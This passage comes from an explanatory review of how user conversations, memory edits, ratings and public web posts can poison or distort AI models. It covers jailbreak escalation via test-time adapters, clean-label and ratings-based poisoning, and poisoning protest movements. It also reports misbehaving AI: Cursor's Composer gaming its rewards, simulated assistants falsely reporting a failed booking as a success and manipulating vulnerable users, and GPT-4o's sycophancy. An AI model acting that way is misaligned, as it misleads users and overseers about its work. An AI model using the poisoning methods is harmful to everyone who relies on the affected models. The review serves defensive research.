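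### Risky memories without an attacker

An agent can also corrupt its own memory by drawing too broad a lesson from an ordinary request. Suppose a user in a hurry tells an agent to send one email without asking first. If the agent records that this user doesn't want to confirm emails, it may send a more important one without asking months later.

In May 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues tested this in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, using simulated 24-turn conversations in English and Chinese. They ran OpenClaw with four models and examined how its saved files had changed. Each changed file received a score from 0 to 3 for each of three dangers: asking for permission less often, using tools more freely, and acting without safety checks. The researchers averaged the three scores, multiplied the average by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and added up the results for all the files.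 For example, an edit to the main memory file, which has a weight of 3, that scored 3 for permission and 0 for the other dangers would add 3 × (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3 points.

Routine conversations produced average totals from 3.90 with Grok 4.20 to 6.66 with MiniMax M2.7. The researchers also added one injected message, in four versions, to copies of the same conversations. With GPT-5.4, the routine conversations averaged 5.47 and the four injected versions ranged from 5.03 to 5.96. The injected message made little difference, so most of the risky changes came from the ordinary chat.

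A language model wrote these conversations, which might have made them unusually likely to produce bad habits. Xu and colleagues therefore took 50 harmless exchanges from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chats, and expanded each into 24 turns. The scores were lower than for the synthetic conversations, but all four models still made some risky changes. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, although the researchers extended the chats and no user had held these conversations with OpenClaw.

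The scores probably overstate the danger. When seven people judged 40 of the edits, the scoring method flagged 86.7% of the edits that most of the judges considered risky, but also many that they considered minor. The study measured what the agents wrote in their files, not whether the agents later did anything harmful.

A filter for injected text can't prevent this problem, since no outsider is involved. Xu and colleagues had other models review each change to the files and undo the risky ones. The most effective version reduced the average scores to 0.14 or less, missed only 4–5% of risky edits, and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it would also undo 49–61% of harmless edits. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits, which would add to the approval requests that people already tend to accept without reading.

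### Learning during a conversation

Unlike stored memory, test-time learning changes some of a model's weights while people use it, usually so that the model adapts to their subject. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) studies the risks of a chatbot that works this way.

The system keeps the model's main weights, θ, fixed and adds a much smaller set called an adapter, φ, which has no effect at the start of the session. The model answers user message t using θ and the current adapter, φₜ₋₁. The system then adjusts the adapter to φₜ, so that the model would have predicted message t a little better. This is the pretraining method described earlier, applied to a single message. The updates don't use the model's own replies. Each user message therefore influences later answers through both the context and the adapter.

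Feng and colleagues prepared 100 series of 12 escalating queries, each ending in a harmful request. They sent every series to four small open-weight models twice, once with adapter updates and once without. The adapter learned from the first 11 queries but not the final request. Another model judged whether the final response complied. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, first in a single response and then in at least one of ten responses.

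| Model | One response, no updates | One response, updates | Best of ten, no updates | Best of ten, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the success rate by 13 percentage points with one response and by 22.25 points with the best of ten. The two Qwen models complied with at least half of the requests even without updates, so an ordinary jailbreak accounted for much of the danger in those models. Updates made the largest relative difference to Llama and Gemma, which had been more resistant.

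The user's messages were identical in both sessions, but the model's replies could differ, and those replies became part of the context. To separate the two effects, the researchers took Qwen3-8B's conversation from a session without updates and added the adapter from the session with updates. With the conversation held fixed, the adapter raised the success rate for one response from 59% to 66%. When the system learned from unrelated text, or from harmless text on the same subject, most of the increase disappeared on all four models.

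Feng and colleagues then tested two safeguards. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, screened each user query separately. It flagged all 100 series before the final request, on average at about the seventh query. The researchers had written the queries in advance and had not adapted them to evade the screen, so an attacker who knew about Qwen3Guard might do better.

The other safeguard looked for changes in the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. If an adapter had made the model generally less safe, the model should have become better at predicting a fixed set of harmful responses. In tests on Qwen3-8B, this detector caught none of the 73 successful attacks. Checking after every update instead of once at the end flagged 80% of the attack sessions, but also 81% of 400 harmless ones.

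The detector probably failed because the adapter's effect was narrow. When the researchers removed the conversation and kept the adapter, Qwen3-8B's compliance with the request at the end of that session rose from 1% to 8%. Its compliance with the other 99 requests rose only to 2.1%.

The effect was also temporary, because the system in the study discards the adapter when the session ends. The attacker therefore changes only the model in their own session. Other users would be at risk only if a company kept the adapter and used it for them, or later trained a shared model on the conversation.

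## Whether users can poison a later model: three views

When a company trains a shared model on its users' conversations, one person could change how the next version behaves for everyone. Some researchers think an attacker could do this deliberately through ordinary use. Others think the way companies train models makes that very hard. A third group worries more about users who don't intend to change the model but reward it for flattering or misleading them.

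### Poisoning through ordinary use

The argument that such an attack is practical begins with how companies collect data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that people had submitted through its website. An attacker can submit material the same way as anyone else.

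Wan and colleagues mainly study backdoors triggered by an ordinary phrase, such as a person's name. The attacker adds some examples containing the phrase to a much larger pool of normal training examples, without access to the model's weights. The trained model then makes mistakes when the phrase appears. Developers train models on many tasks so that the models can handle unfamiliar ones, and Wan and colleagues argue that a planted association can spread to new tasks in the same way.

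In a dirty-label attack, the attacker supplies both the inputs and wrong responses to them. This works only if the company accepts data without checking it. In a clean-label attack, every response is correct, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong, and the attack could work even if the company wrote the responses itself. The difference matters for chatbots because users write the prompts but the model writes the replies.

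*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and rate responses. The attacker can't write the model's reply, but can write a prompt that makes a particular reply more likely. If the reply contains the false claim the attacker wants, the attacker rates it highly. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, possibly even when other people ask about the subject normally.

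Hillel and colleagues list three reasons why people have thought user feedback fairly safe, and argue that none of them is enough protection. The first is that a company combines ratings from many users, so one person's should count for little. The second is that preference tuning is supposed to change a model's tone and style but not what it knows. The third is that users can rate only what the model produces.

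The researchers answer the point about numbers with a hypothesis that would explain their results. Each rated response adjusts the model's weights slightly. If an attacker always rewards the same claim, these adjustments all push the model in the same direction. Other people's ratings of recipes and cover letters push it in unrelated directions, so they don't cancel the attacker's, however many there are.

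The hypothesis assumes that the other ratings are unrelated to the attacker's subject. If thousands of people ask about that subject and reward accurate answers, their ratings work against the attacker's. Ordinary feedback should therefore protect a popular subject better than an obscure one.

### Obstacles in production training

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that most poisoning research assumes the attacker can get material into the training data, which is difficult to do. Large developers seldom disclose what data they use. Meta took much of the pretraining text for its Llama models from the web, but filtered it for safety and quality first. The paper says that developers also supervise the creation of instruction and preference data, then clean it. An outsider would have to get material through these checks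 without knowing what they are.

An attacker who succeeded would lose control of the material. The company may later train the model on other data, with different methods and goals, and each stage can weaken what the model learned earlier. For example, something planted during instruction tuning may fade when preference tuning trains the model to give responses people like. Even after release, examples in the model's context can counteract a planted behaviour.

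An attacker who plants text for training also gets very little feedback. They have to wait for a new model, and if it behaves no differently, they can't tell whether the company never collected the text, filtered it out or trained the effect away. With a prompt injection, the attacker can often see quickly whether it worked and try again.

The argument about access is strongest for companies that produce their own instruction and preference data. It is weaker for companies that train on conversations, because their users write some of the data by using the product. Those companies can still filter the data, but a filter for unsafe or badly written text may let through a polite, well-written falsehood.

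He and colleagues don't claim that poisoning is impossible, but they want researchers to show realistic ways of getting material into training data, and they cite earlier work on Wikipedia as a good example. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only open-weight models and that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about systems that neither group could examine.

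### Approval without an attacker

The third view is that a model can learn harmful behaviour from users who do not intend to teach it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training a model to win approval reinforces whatever produces approval, which can include flattery and lies as well as helpful answers.

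The researchers give several reasons why sincere ratings can reward the wrong thing. People like responses that confirm their opinions. They also rate a response when they receive it, but bad advice may cause harm months later. And they can't always see what the model did. In one of the researchers' simulations, a user asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to be displeased when told about it, so training teaches the assistant to say that the booking succeeded.

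The simulations also included a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and gave everyone else normal responses. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only when certain cues are present, although no attacker planted it. A tester who doesn't resemble the vulnerable users might never see it.

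This makes some of the defences in the previous view less useful. Many users can dilute one person's odd ratings, but not a preference that most of them share. Even a preference that few people share may survive if the model learns to apply it only to them. Searching for malicious accounts would not help either, because the users are honest.

Williams and colleagues used other language models as the users in these experiments, and they acknowledge that these simulated users did not always react as real people would. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would respond similarly. They also expect the problem to arise with any training method that is good at maximising ratings, because imperfect feedback causes it.

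Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI published an account of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in its GPT-4o model. Hillel and colleagues cite the case as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback. Williams and colleagues also list deliberate poisoning among the causes of bad ratings, but in their account the harm can occur without an attacker.

### People who write for future models

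Some people want to change AI systems. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after its launch, because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. People who want to influence today's models usually post on the public web, which companies collect for pretraining, instead of typing into a chatbot.

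*I'm worried about adversarial training data*, on the blog vgel.me, was an early warning about such posts. When it was written, OpenAI was still telling its models that their knowledge ended in 2021, so the models had seen little text written since chatbots became popular. The blogger argued that companies would eventually have to train on newer text, and predicted spam "not meant for humans" but meant to manipulate language models. The blogger thought influencing models could become at least as valuable as ranking high in search results.

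By 2026, poisoning training data had become a form of protest. The Poison Fountain project, which started in January, states on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, it asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty code. A member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. They believe that AI threatens humanity and that regulation alone can't stop it. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes that the project drew on research suggesting that a small amount of bad data can be enough to poison a model. Its founders have therefore in effect adopted the first view.

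The Reddit community r/poisonai also began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Reddit has left the community alone because it is "clearly satire", a spokesperson told AdNews (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). Some artists instead use a tool called Nightshade, which makes small changes to their pictures so that AI systems have more trouble learning from them.

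Supporters can present poisoning as legitimate resistance. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares it with sabotage in past labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Critics worry about who would be harmed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the specialised systems hospitals and banks use often have narrower data and fewer checks than a big commercial chatbot. Poisoning, if it works at all, may therefore work best on these systems, which the protesters weren't targeting.

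Companies have a commercial reason to do something similar. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported in June that sellers of peptides were filling a Reddit community for biohackers with posts meant to influence chatbots' answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether people call this poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their perspective.

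### Evidence that such posts work

The protesters' best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search results included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai had been spreading the story. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, concluded that the members seemed to have achieved their goal of feeding misinformation to AI models.

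The posts had influenced an AI product, but probably not through training. They gave the date of Trump's death as 7 June, and Dellinger's article appeared on 25 June. That left less than three weeks for Anthropic, Mistral or OpenAI, whose models DuckDuckGo uses, to train on the posts and release a new model. As with the hot-dog page, live search is a much more likely explanation. Ford's statement that such attacks are "pretty effective" is reasonable for AI search, but this case doesn't show that it holds for training.

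There is even less evidence about Poison Fountain. Futurism said it was unclear how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the faulty code. The blogger at vgel.me did make a model recommend a product that doesn't exist, but the model was GPT-2, which was tiny and already old. The blogger also put the examples straight into its instruction-tuning data, so the experiment didn't test whether a public post would reach that data.

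Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining, and replaced existing comments in their saved copies with planted text. They posted nothing online. They then processed the pages with the tools and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would put planted text in the final dataset is the product of three probabilities:

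P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

Multiplying the three estimates, 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, gives about 0.13%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments could in principle reach more documents than Wikipedia contains. But that would require someone to post on every page in the archive that has comments. For a single page known to have comments, the chance is about one in 25 (71.9% × 5.5%).

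The real figure could be lower, because the estimate assumes that the attacker can post on all of these pages and that no moderator deletes the comment. Commercial developers may also use stricter filters than Dolma 3's. However, those filters treated the planted text much like ordinary comments, 7.2% of which passed. They screened for poor writing and could not detect that a comment was written for a future model.

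Whether poisoning works also depends on the kind of text, because some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change its opinions survived. A protester who wants to break a model may therefore have a harder time than a company that wants it to prefer a product. The same study found that placing the text in adverts would not work, because the crawler doesn't save it.

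Graf and colleagues also trained small models on controlled amounts of planted text and shifted the models' preferences between pairs of competing companies. Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models. This result supports He and colleagues' point about later training stages, although even the largest of them was far smaller than leading commercial models. All of this evidence concerns public web pages. Private conversations reach a company by another route, and the company may filter them differently.

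### The questions that divide the views

Users can poison a model through ratings or teach it to flatter them only if the company trains on what they type or rate. Otherwise, someone who wants to influence the company's next model has to rely on public posts. Companies disclose in their policies what data they may use, but not which conversations they select or how much those conversations count in training.

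If conversations are used for training, a user could poison a later model only if prompts and ratings gave them enough control. In Wan and colleagues' stronger attacks, the attacker writes the model's responses, which a chatbot user can't do. A fair test would limit the attacker to prompts and ratings, then check how the trained model answers ordinary questions. If the model repeated the false claim only in conversations like the attacker's, the attack would pose little risk to other users.

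A large company's size could help protect it if an attacker must supply a fixed share of the training data, because every additional user makes the attack harder, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. The effect also has to last through any later training, which He and colleagues say may weaken or overwrite it.

Finally, developers might notice the change before releasing the model. They would probably catch a model that flattered everyone, if they tested for flattery. A false claim about an obscure subject, or bad advice given to only a few vulnerable people, would be much easier to miss. Hillel and colleagues' models scored about the same on a general knowledge test before and after the attack. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often did no worse than the originals on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

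## How companies train on user conversations, and what has gone wrong

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all tell users that they may train models on conversations with their consumer chatbots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policies, help pages and notices from those four companies, Amazon and Microsoft. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so for Amazon the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot.

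### Whose conversations the companies may use

The companies have revised several of these documents since then. The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's page about its training data, and related policies.

| Company | Does it train on consumer chats? | How long does it keep them? | Does it train on business chats? |
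|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns a setting off | Until the user deletes them | Not by default |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Up to five years if the setting is on, 30 days if not | Not by default |
| Google | Yes, if the user's "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, three years if a person reviewed them | Not without permission |
| Meta | Yes | As long as it "needs" them | It may use customers' chats with businesses |

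Anthropic's rules changed the most. Until September 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked existing users to accept new terms and decide by 8 October whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as a choice, while King and colleagues describe it as a switch to training by default. The new terms covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed.

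The Stanford paper's text reports no clear way to opt out at Google, but its table lists one, and Google's current notice describes how to turn Keep Activity off. In March 2025, Google said that Gemini's activity setting was on by default for adults. Even with Keep Activity off, Google can still use chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

Meta gives users the least control. In November 2024, Meta let people opt out only in Brazil and Europe, although users elsewhere could delete their chats to keep them out of future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Meta's "business" chats in the table are those in which members of the public message a business and Meta's AI replies, whereas the other three companies' are mostly conversations between employees and an assistant their employer pays for.

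OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting. OpenAI may do something similar with conversations in a programme that gives approved users more help with sensitive cybersecurity work.

### What happens when a user rates a response

Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down can override a user's decision to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user rates one response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if they have turned training off. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists ratings separately from the user's general permission, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years. When Keep Activity is off, feedback to Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them.

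Anthropic and Google have different policies on ratings from business users. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on a business conversation if someone rates it, though the organisation can remove the rating buttons. Google says it doesn't use ratings from its Workspace office software to train the models behind that software.

These rules matter a great deal for privacy but do little to keep out an attacker, who can leave training on or rate a response. Honest users who opt out may even help the attacker slightly, because their conversations would have diluted the attacker's. Excluding business chats has the same effect, and it leaves training data that comes mainly from services anyone can join.

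Text written by a stranger may also enter the pool of possible training data through a user's conversation. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat, but it includes data collected through Claude's browser extension. Google's saved activity can include uploaded files and information from websites that people visit with Gemini. A malicious web page could therefore affect an agent that reads it, and its text could remain in the pool for months. No company says how often it trains on such material.

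### What the policies leave out

A company with permission to train on a conversation won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states more clearly than most policies that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. But it says little else about the process, except that OpenAI keeps some data and reduces the personal information in it before training.

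The four companies' terms and help pages don't explain how many conversations each company selects, which training stage it uses them for, how it turns a rating into a reward, or whether it limits the influence of a single account. An outsider would need to know these things to estimate the risk of poisoning.

Google says human reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. Because users supply only the prompts in these examples, they could not plant a false answer directly. They could still attempt the clean-label attacks described by Wan and colleagues, in which every response is correct.

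Meta says it removes duplicates and low-quality content, which should at least keep someone from filling the training data with thousands of copies of the same text. Much of the other processing the companies describe is meant to protect privacy. Microsoft, for instance, told users that it removes names, phone numbers and addresses before training, but this would not remove a false claim about a product.

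Some privacy measures could make poisoning harder to investigate. Anthropic separates chats from user IDs before using them, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. These measures protect ordinary users, but if a company later identified a malicious account, it might be unable to find everything the account had contributed unless it had kept another record or screened the account's chats before removing the ID.

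### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, has published a much fuller account of how it trains on users' behaviour. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so every suggestion gets a clear reaction. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions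 than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle begins when Cursor's editor records how people respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards, using signs such as whether the user keeps an edit and whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction.

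Cursor then adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users, whose reactions supply the data for the next cycle. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

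One reason for the speed is that this kind of reinforcement learning works best on data from the same model that Cursor is about to update. Rewards based on data from a much older version would apply to choices that the current model might no longer make. Cursor also needs large batches because people's reactions are noisy. For example, a programmer may delete good code after changing their mind about the project.

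When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often with the improved version. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The company doesn't say how many people took part or whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If the first is relative, a rate of 80% would rise to about 81.8%.

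Cursor wanted these changes, and the gains are modest, but they show that ordinary use can alter a commercial model's weights within hours and measurably affect other people's work.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer also found ways to score well without helping users. To read a file or run a command, the model has to produce a valid tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid calls, so those examples earned no reward or penalty. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as bad results.

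Another part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured writing the code over asking another question. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

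Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes cheating riskier but also easier to catch. In a simulated task, a model that finds a loophole gets a higher score. Real users want working software and will complain or undo the edit if they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem, much as a bug report would.

This argument is convincing for failures that users notice quickly. A programmer will soon see that code doesn't run, but may keep an edit with a security hole for months, and the reward will count that edit as a success. The argument also depends on the reward measuring what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The reward failed to do this in the case of the unnecessary questions, and Cursor discovered the problem from its own statistics.

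Cursor's account concerns a model that games its rewards, not users who deliberately send misleading signals. A five-hour cycle would help such users by removing one obstacle that He and colleagues described, the long wait to find out whether planted data has had any effect. But each batch contains billions of tokens, and one person's behaviour is a tiny part of that. This protection could weaken if Cursor adapts Composer to particular organisations, an idea it is exploring, because each organisation's version would learn from far fewer people.

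### Learning from the user's next message

A rating or a deleted edit shows a developer only that something was good or bad, but users often explain what was wrong in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on these messages without having anyone label them.

The method uses the model as its own teacher. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's response and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ in the response, the researchers calculate how likely the model was to choose that token, then how likely it would have been if it had known in advance what the user was going to say. They compare the two probabilities:

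Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ given x, o and the earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ given x and the earlier tokens) ]

If knowing the user's message lowers a token's probability from 40% to 10%, Aᵢ is log 0.25, or about −1.39, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. If knowing the message instead raises the probability from 40% to 60%, Aᵢ is about +0.41 and training makes the token more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "yes" followed by an explanation, and complains. The method, which needs no separate reward model, penalises the explanation.

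The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They chose conversations that contained user feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and it also improved slightly on tests of writing, knowledge, mathematics and coding. When they trained it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the instruction-following score still rose to 84.5%, but the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

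The method can adapt much faster to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the updated model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. A shared model would learn more slowly from any one user, because it would also learn from other people with different preferences.

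Messages unrelated to the previous response produced almost no change, which should protect the model from much of the noise in real conversations, but not from hostile users. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". It measures how much a message changes the model's assessment of its own response, and a false correction can change that assessment as much as a true one if the model accepts it.

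The researchers also warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. They suggest that developers might give the model principles for interpreting feedback when it looks back at a response. That defence would depend on the model's judgement about whom to believe, which also fails in many prompt injections. A company could also screen the conversations before training.

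### Tay and its hostile users

In March 2016, trolls led Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages on Twitter. Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, or about 100 times a minute over the 16 hours it was online.

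Some users almost certainly provoked Tay's offensive messages on purpose. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. What Tay learned from these users is much less clear. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that the chatbot began by parroting users and eventually generated offensive tweets of its own.

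Parroting requires no learning, since a program can repeat text it has just received. The tweets that Tay generated itself are more suggestive of learning, but they could have come from updated weights, from stored phrases or from the conversation Tay was replying to. The promise on Tay's website doesn't settle which. The full sentence said that Tay would become smarter so that the experience could be "more personalized for you", and a system can do that by keeping notes about each user. Tay is therefore good evidence that a coordinated group can quickly corrupt a public chatbot that adapts to its users, but not that the group poisoned its training.

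### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The role of training is much clearer in the case of GPT-4o, but there was no apparent attack. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the new version was excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

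OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to make better use of memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

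An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training will favour it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

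Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If people give flattering responses higher ratings, a model trained to flatter them will also do well in a trial based on ratings. This seriously weakens Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating. Wider use revealed the problem within days, but by then OpenAI had released the model to ChatGPT's general users, who numbered 500 million a week by its own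 count.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, in a fuller account, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would consider blocking a release over problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality, even if the ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early.

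### Whether users have poisoned a production model on purpose

None of the Tay, GPT-4o and Composer incidents is a confirmed case of users deliberately poisoning a major production model through its training. Confirming one would require evidence that users intended to change the model and that training on their conversations or ratings caused the change. Tay's attackers had that intention, but the public accounts don't show that training was responsible. Training did change GPT-4o, and user ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI describes no attack, and people's ordinary liking for agreement is enough to explain what happened. Composer exploited flaws in Cursor's rewards without help from malicious users.

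That is weak evidence about whether anyone has tried, or succeeded on a small scale. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it appeared in so many conversations. If a model repeated one false claim about a little-known product, the few people who noticed would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether the claim came from chats, public web pages or a live search.

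A company could investigate by searching its training data for the claim, then retraining from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect conversations. If the claim disappeared, those conversations were probably responsible. Only the company has the records to do this for a commercial model, and retraining a large one is expensive. Researchers can make the same comparison on smaller models whose training data they control.

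## Experiments in changing a model through prompts and ratings

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested poisoning on small models whose training data they control completely. The studies differ most in what the attacker could write. In some, the attacker wrote the responses the model learned from, while in others the attacker could only write prompts and rate the model's responses, as a chatbot user does.

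### Three studies from 2023

Wan and colleagues gave their attacker the most control, letting the attacker write whole training examples, including the responses. In the main experiment, they trained models to judge whether texts were positive or negative, or toxic or harmless, using about 5,000 ordinary examples. The attacker added 20 to 400 more that linked a chosen phrase with a positive judgement.

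The researchers then showed the models negative texts containing the phrase, taken from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels, judged 92.8% of these texts to be positive. When all the labels were correct, the rate was 55.6% with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

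Those models only had to pick a label. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned instruction data on 12 models that wrote longer text. The attacker supplied 1% of the data, aiming to make the models include certain names, places or years in their writing. On average, the attack succeeded in 21.1% to 57.7% of outputs, depending on how the attacker had written the examples. In one test, ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models used an average of 39, so they had learned a general habit rather than just memorised the examples.

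*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied chatbots that keep learning from recent conversations. The attacker controlled only the user's side of some conversations. But these chatbots learn to imitate their users' messages, because training on their own replies could reinforce their mistakes. Anything the attacker typed could therefore become an example of how to reply, which gives an attacker more control than a rating does.

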